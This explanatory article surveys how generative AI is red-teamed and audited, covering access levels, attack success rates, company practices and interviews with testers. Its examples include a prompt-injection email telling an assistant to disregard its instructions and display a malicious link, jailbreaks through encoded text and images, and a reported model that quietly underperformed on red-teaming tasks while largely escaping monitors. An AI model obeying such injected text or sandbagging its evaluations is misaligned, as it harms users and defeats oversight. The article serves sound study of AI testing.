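# Red-teaming and auditing generative AI: how it is done and what studies of people and AI agents contribute

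## What red-teaming and auditing of generative AI involve

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find harmful or unintended behaviour. An audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated claims, rules or standards. Developers, governments and outside researchers apply both to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to instructions. The two overlap, since an auditor may commission a red team and use its findings as evidence. Evaluation is a broader term for any test that measures a property of a system.

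Suppose an online retailer runs a shopping assistant, a chatbot that recommends products and answers questions about them. A red-teamer might pose as someone whose mother cannot afford her medication and ask which supplements would control her blood sugar instead. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a probe, which is one message or action that a tester sends to the target (the system under test) to see whether it fails. If the assistant recommends a herbal substitute, the red-teamer has found a failure. An evaluator would instead give the assistant a fixed set of ordinary requests, say 500, each with a stated budget, and count how many recommendations exceed it. An auditor would start from a promise the retailer has made, such as that the assistant never gives medical advice, and check it against test results, the assistant's written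 instructions, complaint records and interviews with staff.

The auditor must then decide whether the promise holds. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a determination such as pass or fail as essential to an effective external audit, and uses it to distinguish audits from risk assessments. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming one specific claim and "assessment" for any mixture of verification and evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" more narrowly, for a particular test within a broader assessment that may also draw on documents and interviews.

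### Who examines, and what they can see

A developer that examines its own system carries out a first-party audit. Writers disagree about how to distinguish second parties from third parties. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) defines a second party as another team in the same organisation, a related organisation or a customer, working from internal information, and a third party as an independent outsider. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts contractors hired by the developer as second parties, and only organisations with no contractual tie to it as third parties. A consultancy that the developer pays to test its shopping assistant is therefore a third party under the first definition but a second party under the other. The wider usage, in which a third party is any assessor who belongs neither to the developer nor to its customer, fits the paid outside auditors that Brundage and colleagues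 discuss.

Who pays the auditor still matters under the wider usage. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites past cases in which auditors were compromised because the audited firm selected, paid or employed them, and others in which nondisclosure agreements kept findings secret. Independence is also of little use without access, and the article mentions auditors who struggled to get any.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what it exposes. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, deployment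 details and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues also list governance records, staff interviews and versions of the model with few safeguards.

When the shopping assistant refuses the question about supplements, an auditor who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter caught the word "medication". If it was the filter, a reworded question might get through. Casper and colleagues make the same point about hidden components, and add that a developer who knows the tests can fix the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access allows more efficient searches for failures, and further training can reveal harmful abilities that do not appear in ordinary use.

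*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box testing, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and one standard procedure can serve many systems. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box testing alone is too little for a rigorous audit. Even full access to the model can't show whether managers acted on a warning, so an auditor also needs to read documents and talk to people.

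Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

### From war games to chatbots

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, which set a "red team" modelling Soviet behaviour against a "blue team" representing the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, and their red teams think like an adversary to map the weaknesses one could exploit. Some security writers insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", arguing that treating it as one could lead people to share less about vulnerabilities.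 Park and colleagues, by contrast, call red-teaming a form of AI auditing.

Older red teams examined plans, routines and organisations as well as technology. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that red-teaming of generative AI consists mostly of prompting a finished system and seldom examines the organisation that built it or the society that will use it.

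The US government's October 2023 executive order on AI gave red-teaming a central place and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer and colleagues objected that this left open the main questions of which harms to test for, who should do the testing, what resources they need, and what to do with the results. They examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release, but crowdworkers on a time limit kept returning to subjects where harmful output was easy to produce. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

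The authors called red-teaming "ill-structured" and warned that presenting it as the cure for every risk verged on "security theater". They also credited the exercises with finding harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. They relied on public disclosures and studied models from 2023 or earlier, so their findings cannot establish what companies did in private or do now.

Standards for AI red-teaming have been slow to develop. In April 2025, ISO/IEC, a partnership of two international standards organisations, registered a project for a technical specification on AI red-teaming, with guidance on terms, risks and how to plan an exercise. A companion ISO/IEC draft on testing text-generating systems includes red-teaming among its methods. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes the field as fragmented and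 lacking standard methods, unlike computer security, which has mature frameworks.

### The steps of an exercise

The team first decides which version of the shopping assistant to attack, which safeguards will be active, and what the imagined attacker can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who can only type messages from one who can plant text in what a system's tools return, or write to its memory. Rules of engagement limit what testers may do, for instance by requiring them to use dummy accounts and never touch a real customer's order.

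The scope of testing widens if the assistant can place orders or contact sellers. It is then an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shifts the focus of testing for agents from harmful text to harmful actions. For example, an assistant might refuse to reveal a customer's address while sending it to a seller through a tool, and a tester who read only the reply would record a pass.

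Then the team chooses harm categories. Park and colleagues list eight for shopping assistants:

- safety, meaning recommendations that risk physical or financial harm
- bias, or discriminatory treatment of users
- hallucination, the invention of product facts
- privacy failures
- guardrail failure, in which the assistant abandons its assigned role
- manipulation, such as false urgency
- constraint violation, such as ignoring a budget or a dietary limit
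- overconfidence

These definitions determine what counts as a successful attack. Under Feffer and colleagues' checklist, the team also sets a threshold of acceptable risk before the attack begins, when nobody has results to defend yet.

The attackers may be specialists, members of the public or language models. In automated testing, an attack model writes the probes, the target answers, and a language model acting as a judge scores the answers and decides which ones fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends automation for volume and human experts for attacks that take several steps or depend on context. Some probes include an untrue claim about a product in the question to check whether the assistant corrects it. Others begin harmlessly and loosen a restriction over several turns. To look for bias, a tester can send the same request twice, changing only one stated characteristic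 of the shopper, and compare the recommendations.

To score an agent, the team needs its whole record, including tool calls and changes to memory. The team then reports what it tried and what worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sorts the response into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. The retailer might immediately instruct its assistant to refer medical questions to a pharmacist, later rebuild how it retrieves health products, and accept that it sometimes sounds too certain about a sofa's colour.

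Testers retest the system after developers fix a flaw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises teams to turn every successful attack into an automated test that each new version must pass before release. Passing shows only that the old attacks no longer work, so testers also need to try new variants. Any change to the model, its tools or its instructions is a reason to repeat the testing.

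### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, the share of probes that produce the failure they are looking for. If 4 of 100 probes draw medical advice from the assistant, the rate is 4%. Many published studies count requests instead of probes and score a request as a success if any of several tries works, which can change the rate greatly.

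Let *p* be the chance that a single probe succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If tries are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In Park and colleagues' shopping experiment, auditors who worked without AI help had an average success rate of 4%. With *p* = 4% and *k* = 50, the probability that all fifty tries fail is 0.96^50, or about 13%. An attacker who keeps trying therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries.

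The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another, which is rarely true in practice. Requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them never break the assistant and the other half break it 8% of the time, for an average of 4%. Fifty tries at one randomly chosen request then succeed about 49% of the time. If 4% of requests always work and the rest never do, fifty tries at the same request are no better than one. Attackers who learn from each refusal raise their chance of success. And if the assistant's settings make it return the same answer to the same message every time, repeating the message doesn't improve the odds.

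Repetition matters in real tests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2, an older open model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording. (A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.) With one answer per request, a language-model judge detected no successes. With 100 answers per request, it detected at least one success for half of the requests.

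A comparison can also mislead when one attack gets more tries than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack could pick from 392 answers per request, while the second had only one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per answer has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is poor evidence that the first attack was better.

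Scorers introduce their own errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. A scorer that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while their language-model judge counted 4. In a review of 50 answers from one target, 31 had only translated the request back into English, which explains why the first count was so high.

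Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected measured rate as the true rate times the share of real failures that the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share of them that the judge wrongly flags. If the true rate is 4% and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the measured rate will be 8.4% on average, and more than half of the flagged answers will be harmless.

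### Where people and agents meet in an audit

A shopping assistant helps or harms people through its conversations with them. Park and colleagues observe that whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked and what that person will do with it. For example, a shopper may not mention an illness, or may trust a confident answer without checking it. Auditors can use human-agent interaction studies, which observe or test how people and AI agents behave when they work or talk together, to decide which of these situations to test. They can also use these studies to check whether a simulated user, a language model playing a person, is a fair substitute for the real shopper.

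Auditors increasingly use AI agents in their work. In Park and colleagues' system, one agent suggests probes, another flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report, while a person chooses what to send and makes the final decision on what counts as a failure. In their experiment, the agents increased the number of successful attacks but also made auditors rely on the agents' judgments. Because such an audit depends partly on the quality of the agents, they need testing too.

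Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause developers to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its reasoning records contained moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of the samples, against none in the comparison condition. OpenAI treats such signs as one of several validity checks that a report should include, because a model's good behaviour when it suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

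The conclusions auditors can draw depend on the kind of evidence they have. One successful attack shows that a failure can happen, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", but a hundred unsuccessful attacks do not prove that it cannot. Company reports show what a developer says it tested, and interviews show how practitioners describe their work, but neither gives a dependable failure rate. Competitions uncover weaknesses that a small team might miss. A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one change, while logs of real use record only what people did. Independent tests and company-wide assessments can check a developer's account as far as their access allows. An incident investigation can reconstruct one failure in detail but does not show how common such failures are.

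## How company red teams work, by their own account

Several large AI developers have published accounts of how their red teams work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) was written by Microsoft employees and describes the company's AI Red Team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 red-teaming exercises, which it calls operations, on more than 100 products. Some of these were standalone models, and others were applications built around a model, such as Microsoft's copilot assistants.

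### How Microsoft describes a finding

The team describes a finding in five parts:

- the system, meaning the model or application under test
- the actor, or the person the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the stages of the attack, the methods at each stage and the steps needed to repeat it
- the weakness that made the attack possible
- the impact, or the harm that could follow

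Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant to disregard its existing instructions and display a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, and the technique is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model will read. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they process. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or send private data to the scammer. Where possible, the team labels tactics and techniques with terms from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods.

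The team starts planning with impact, although it comes last in the write-up. They ask what harm could occur, given what the system can do and where people will use it, and then work back to how someone could cause it. The same model carries more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. A model's abilities also narrow the search. For example, large models can often read encoded text, so an attacker might hide a request in it, but trying this on a small model that can't decode the text would waste time.

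Microsoft's testers play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it unintentionally than when an attacker has worked to produce it, and they criticize most safety research for looking only at attackers. In one operation, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

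### A chatbot and a user in distress

Another of the report's five case studies examines how a chatbot responds to a person in distress. The team was looking for harm to a user's mental health, so the actor was a distressed user who was not trying to make the system fail. In conversations of several turns, testers played roles that included someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. A single message would have been a poor test because people may reveal distress gradually, and a reply that suits a sad user may be dangerous once that user has mentioned self-harm.

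The team then had to decide which replies were failures. Testers can fairly easily see whether an email assistant has displayed a malicious link, but they have no such simple check for a reply to a grieving person. The red team was therefore working with Microsoft Research and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testers. These cover the background to each scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms to the user by severity. The guidelines were unfinished when the report came out, so the team had started testing before it had settled on a definition of failure.

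Bullwinkel and colleagues list the weakness as improper safety training and the impact as possible harm to the user's mental health and wellbeing. They do not name the chatbot or report how many conversations there were, what the chatbot replied or whether anything changed afterward. Readers can learn from the case how to set up such a test, but not how often the chatbot failed, or whether it failed at all.

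The scheme also fits this case awkwardly. It classes the testers' role-play as "defense evasion", a computer security term, but a bereaved user is not trying to evade anything. The evidence doesn't justify such a confident diagnosis of poor training, since the authors concede elsewhere that they have little insight into why a particular prompt produces harmful content.

### What people do and what tools do

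The growing number of products made it impractical to test everything by hand, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit. PyRIT can generate variations of a prompt, convert prompts into other forms, run attacks over several turns and score the answers. Testers can also use it to repeat a probe many times and estimate how often the system fails.

People still choose which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. Models used as judges work well enough for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and brought in specialists for content that neither the team nor a model could assess. Testers also have to consider how a reply would feel to the recipient and whether its meaning would change in another culture. This work exposes testers to disturbing material, so Bullwinkel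 and colleagues recommend letting them step away when they need to and giving them mental health support.

Much of the report's advice is about keeping attacks realistic. Some academic methods use calculations on a model's internal workings to find a prompt that breaks it. These methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, and the team found that simple methods often worked as well or better. For instance, one image-reading model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same requests appeared in a picture.

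Attacks on whole applications also turned up flaws that had little to do with AI. For example, a video-processing product contained an outdated component that could let an attacker reach the company's internal resources, a flaw that testing only the model's answers would not have revealed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a fixed set of questions about known harms. Red-teaming takes more human effort but can uncover harms that no benchmark covers yet. To explore one such harm, the team got a language model to accept a scammer's aims and connected it to speech software, producing a prototype that could hold a fraudulent conversation aloud. The case study lists the impact as a user falling victim to a scam, but it describes no trial with people who didn't know what they were talking to. It therefore shows that someone could build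 such a system but doesn't establish how many people it would fool.

The last of the report's eight lessons is that the work never ends. Its authors doubt that anyone can make a model completely safe, and aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models until they withstood a wide range of attacks.

### How Microsoft's practice has changed

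Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, a 1.5-fold increase on the year before, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The team now also tests the memory of AI systems, where an attacker can plant false information.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Its red team concentrates on new and high-impact technology and runs around 100 operations a year. Unless single operations covered dozens of launches, the team could have examined only a fraction of them, so much of the testing falls to the product teams. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a testing tool built on PyRIT. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026), RAMPART is meant for engineers, while PyRIT is aimed more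 at security researchers who probe a finished system. Microsoft wants safety testing to be a continuous part of engineering instead of an occasional check.

Microsoft has also written rules for some of the situations in the distressed-user case. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy applies to AI systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember users between sessions. It requires developers to use techniques that prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Microsoft does not say whether the red team's conversations with chatbots led to the policy.

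Tests of Copilot Health, which answers health questions, drew on more people than a red team could supply. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety, and the product team ran separate red-teaming exercises. One risk was that users leave out important details, so the team designed the system to ask follow-up questions. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a more serious cause. A tester who gave all the relevant facts in the first message would have missed this problem.

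Microsoft has also become more critical of its measurements. Its researchers identified "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of judge models, and warned that these gaps could lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. This is a reason to be cautious about automated results, including Microsoft's own.

In a July 2026 post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar of Microsoft's AI Red Team announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). He argued that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires. For one part of the alliance, Microsoft funded AI safety and security research at 18 university laboratories on six continents. The other part is a network of outside specialists who can join red-teaming operations in their own fields.

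The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories owe Microsoft no particular result. They are also small. A University of Washington laboratory received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. The gifts may support useful independent research, but they don't commission anyone to test Microsoft's products. Only the second part of EXTRA does that, and Microsoft was still building the network in 2026. Separately, Microsoft hired or partnered with outside firms and government institutes to assess its systems.

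### Scoring the request and the response separately

A red team also needs to decide how serious each finding is. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI does this for cybersecurity. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so the article is partly an advertisement.

Cybersecurity conversations are hard to score because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A program that scans a network for openings can help its owner close them or help a criminal get in. Scale therefore gives each conversation two scores, the first for how harmful the request was. Graders assign this score before reading the answer, because the answer can make the request look more or less malicious than it was.

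The second score measures what Scale calls capability uplift, or how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Graders ask what the user would still have to do. For example, a user given a general explanation would still have to write the code and find a target, while one given working code would only have to find a target.

The two scores determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. Giving a user a working scanner that could serve an attacker is a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because attackers can split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, and score the request itself.

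In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 single-message prompts written by people. A judge model counted a response as a violation if it was suited to attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

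These figures have a clear denominator, which few company accounts provide. But Scale itself recommends testing models as coding agents, the way attackers use them, and having experts judge what the agents build. Testing with single messages and a judge model is much easier but may miss attacks that succeed over several turns. The very low rates would also be misleading if the judge missed many violations.

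A model can also achieve a low violation rate by refusing too much. Scale counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and its testers write prompts on the same topic in four ways to check that a model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an outside index with a similar aim, measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

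Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is stricter about some of the same requests. It classes work such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its flaws) as "high-risk dual use", and it expected its Fable 5 model to block such requests until the company could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. In its view, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authority, and a model usually cannot check either from the conversation. Blocking the request stops a criminal who poses as a professional, but it also stops the real professional, and a tester using Scale's method could mark that refusal as a failure. The developer therefore has to decide who should have access before anyone can score the answer.

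Scale's uplift score is also limited because graders must infer from a text what its reader could do with it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and argue that researchers should measure it in studies with people. A novice might be unable to run code that an expert grader considers ready to use, or might get it working by asking the model for more help. An answer also adds little uplift if the user could have found the same thing with a search engine.

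### Who attacks, and for how long

Google divides the work between specialised teams. Its AI Red Team imitates hostile governments, criminals and malicious insiders. In an exercise, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), the team first defines an attacker with particular abilities and goals, then works out what that attacker would target and how. It often works with Google's conventional red team, for instance when an attack on an AI system first requires access to an internal network.

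Rules of engagement restrict the team to systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they use dummy accounts in place of real customer data. They must log everything they do, which lets others check their conduct and helps Google's defenders tell an exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders compare the log with what the defenders noticed, so the exercise tests both the AI system and Google's ability to detect attacks.

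Google's separate Content Adversarial Red Team looks for harmful content, including risks to children. It completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). Google also uses automated attacks. Hansen (2025), in written testimony to the US Congress on Google's behalf, described an internal team that "constantly attacks Gemini", the company's main AI model, by automated means. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, advises red teams to go further and build agents that imitate an attacker's agents. Teams can automate one stage of a manual exercise at a time and later connect the stages, until the system can carry out a whole attack on its own.

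In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI described a mixture of manual and automated methods, with outside experts involved in both. By July 2026 it considered existing approaches too hard to scale, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt. During training it earned rewards for successful attacks, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting the attacks and completing their tasks. As those models improved, GPT-Red had to find harder attacks.

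SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. How much of that difference reflects skill depends on how many attempts and how much time each side had. In the accompanying technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), its developers acknowledge that the system has had less training on multi-turn conversations, on images and other media, and on getting models to produce forbidden content. Microsoft's distressed-user test combined long conversations with a judgment about harmful content, so GPT-Red's success elsewhere is weak evidence that it could replace people in that test.

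An automated attacker may also hold back. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that another OpenAI model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. The target may therefore still have flaws even if such a model finds none.

The lengths of these exercises are hard to compare. Microsoft and Google count operations and exercises, which could each take a day or several months, and neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Fabian and Rosenblatt give a typical length. Automated attacks can run continuously. OpenAI also works in concentrated bursts. In November 2026 it announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from a firm called Cathedral would join its staff and use its models to attack its own systems.

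### Who decides on a fix

Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, the red team helped identify the main risks, including prompt injection. The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork must now get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This leaves the fixes to the people who know the product best, but who also want to release it. Other staff review the test results before release, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI provides guidance on the most sensitive uses.

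Google's AI Red Team writes up its results as "attack narratives" and shares them with the teams concerned. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while other internal forums review applications. OpenAI used GPT-Red directly to make its GPT-5.6 model more resistant to attack. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse for public release. The companies make all these decisions internally, and their published accounts contain little about disagreements between red teams and the people who want to launch. Interviews are better suited to studying those disagreements.

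They also say little about what changed as a result of their findings. Only one of the five case studies in Microsoft's 2025 report describes a repair, in which engineers updated a faulty component of a video-processing product and isolated it from the network. Microsoft chose the five from more than 80 operations and didn't explain how. The period covered is also uncertain, because the report, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, counts operations from 2021, while a Microsoft summary dates the 100 products from 2018.

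The 2026 report describes more repairs. While testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, the team noticed that it could add children to a scene when the user hadn't asked for them, such as a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images. This is a useful account of a finding, a fix and the fix's drawback, although Microsoft doesn't say how many more images the filter blocked, harmful or harmless.

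For the next version, MAI-Image-2, reviewers examined more than 2,000 images by hand and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. That could mean five images, a rate of about 0.25%, or twenty, about 1%, and the difference could matter greatly in a product that generates millions of images. The gender-bias study also lacks a figure for how many of the secretaries were women, though testers ran each prompt 50 times. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork has "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks but doesn't give a rate or say what it was higher than. It also describes its nearly 2,500 reviews without saying how many launches reviewers delayed or refused.

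An auditor with access to the company could ask for those numbers, a list of every operation, and the findings that remain open. Outsiders sometimes learn what they need in other ways. Once, external researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to read files without leaving the usual entries in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

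## What interviews with red-teamers reveal

Red-teamers who speak anonymously to researchers can describe arguments that their employers leave out of published reports. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They recruited the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms hired to attack clients' systems. Five were university researchers, and two combined university and government work. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

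Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful answers. They searched public repositories, ranked the people behind the datasets by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed, so the findings apply better to public test material than to company red teams. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events, mostly in 2023, and observed three public events.

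Samples this small are useful for finding problems. If one red-teamer in ten had a particular complaint, a random sample of 17 would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.9^17) of including at least one person with that complaint. But small samples give only a rough estimate of how common a problem is. For example, 19 of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' 22 interviewees had studied only single messages, but even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 97%. These samples weren't random, either. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, and people who recommend each other may share an employer. Two of Ren and colleagues' interviewees gave the same speciality and team size, so they may have been describing the same workplace.

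A red-teamer's detailed account can show how an organisation suppresses a finding. When people in unconnected organisations describe the same thing, the cause is probably not one bad manager.

### Why organisations resist findings

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. At that stage, a serious finding may mean rebuilding a finished product. Ren and colleagues call the reaction to such findings "organisational resistance".

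One tester at an outside firm worked on AI weather-prediction software. His team got it to produce fabricated disaster reports, which managers at first thought they could use to promote the product on social media. The team then got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the system. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture. Leaders ordered the testers to stop. The tester said the leaders "were furious" and wanted the blue team to win. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that letting the blue team win would avoid trouble later.

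Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early, while the design can still change. Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' report preferred to do it late, after other assessments, when they knew what the product was for and who would use it. A company could do both, but that would cost more. One industry practitioner said her team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments.

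Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational mediocracy" for a company's habit of dealing only with the harms that could get it into trouble. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said her company was content to rank second from the bottom on AI safety because regulators would then leave it alone. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass that test and still mislead people without using any of the listed terms. Such lists reflect Chinese content rules, but companies elsewhere also have reason to test only for what regulators check.

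The authors' third cause is "organisational inertia", in which the red team finds little because its working environment discourages a thorough search. One researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to let that knowledge guide their search, so they try attacks the model was trained to resist. In another case, a manager told testers to skip attacks already described online because the engineers "would have fixed it already", an assumption that a retest should check.

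Some of these stories are more about ordinary software than generative AI. The weather team broke into a back end, and a tester of a virtual try-on app described flooding its servers with requests. These stories are good evidence of how managers treat bad news, but weaker evidence of how a chatbot harms the person using it.

### Testing without users

Few of Ren and colleagues' interviewees used research on users to decide what to test. Asked whom they were protecting, interviewees gave vague answers such as teenagers, people who believe things easily, or "only consumers". One company recruited aggressive users to its red team, but as attackers rather than as potential victims.

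A team building an AI therapy product consulted psychologists, who supplied questionnaires that worked well enough in a clinic. But users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the same questions. Long questionnaires could also make people impatient or anxious, so the team shortened them. The psychologists knew about therapy but had not foreseen how people would respond to a machine. A human-agent interaction study could have tested this before launch. Shortening a clinical questionnaire can also make it less accurate, so the shortened versions needed testing too.

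Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users often go unnoticed until after release. A manager of a product for schoolchildren looked for misleading answers, which his team called "not good" because "harmful" seemed too strong. Another interviewee cited a company survey suggesting that an older person given false information by an AI alert would be unlikely to trust the technology again. A red team searching for banned words or bomb instructions would miss both problems. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on testers' accounts. Confirming it would require comparing a red team's findings with users' complaints after launch.

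### How datasets define harm

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people. Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for those that make a model fail. These twenty cared most about the attack success rate and covering a wide variety of prompts. The other two treated red-teaming as a sorting task, in which a system learns from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text.

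Ten interviewees had reused existing datasets, which meant adopting someone else's definition of harm. One took prompts from AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful instructions, and focused on illegal acts as "most important and most straightforward". Another found that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions, consisted largely of the same actions reworded, so an attack that succeeds on many of its prompts may be exploiting the same weakness each time. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with their labels, which means that two teams reporting HarmBench scores may not have run the same test.

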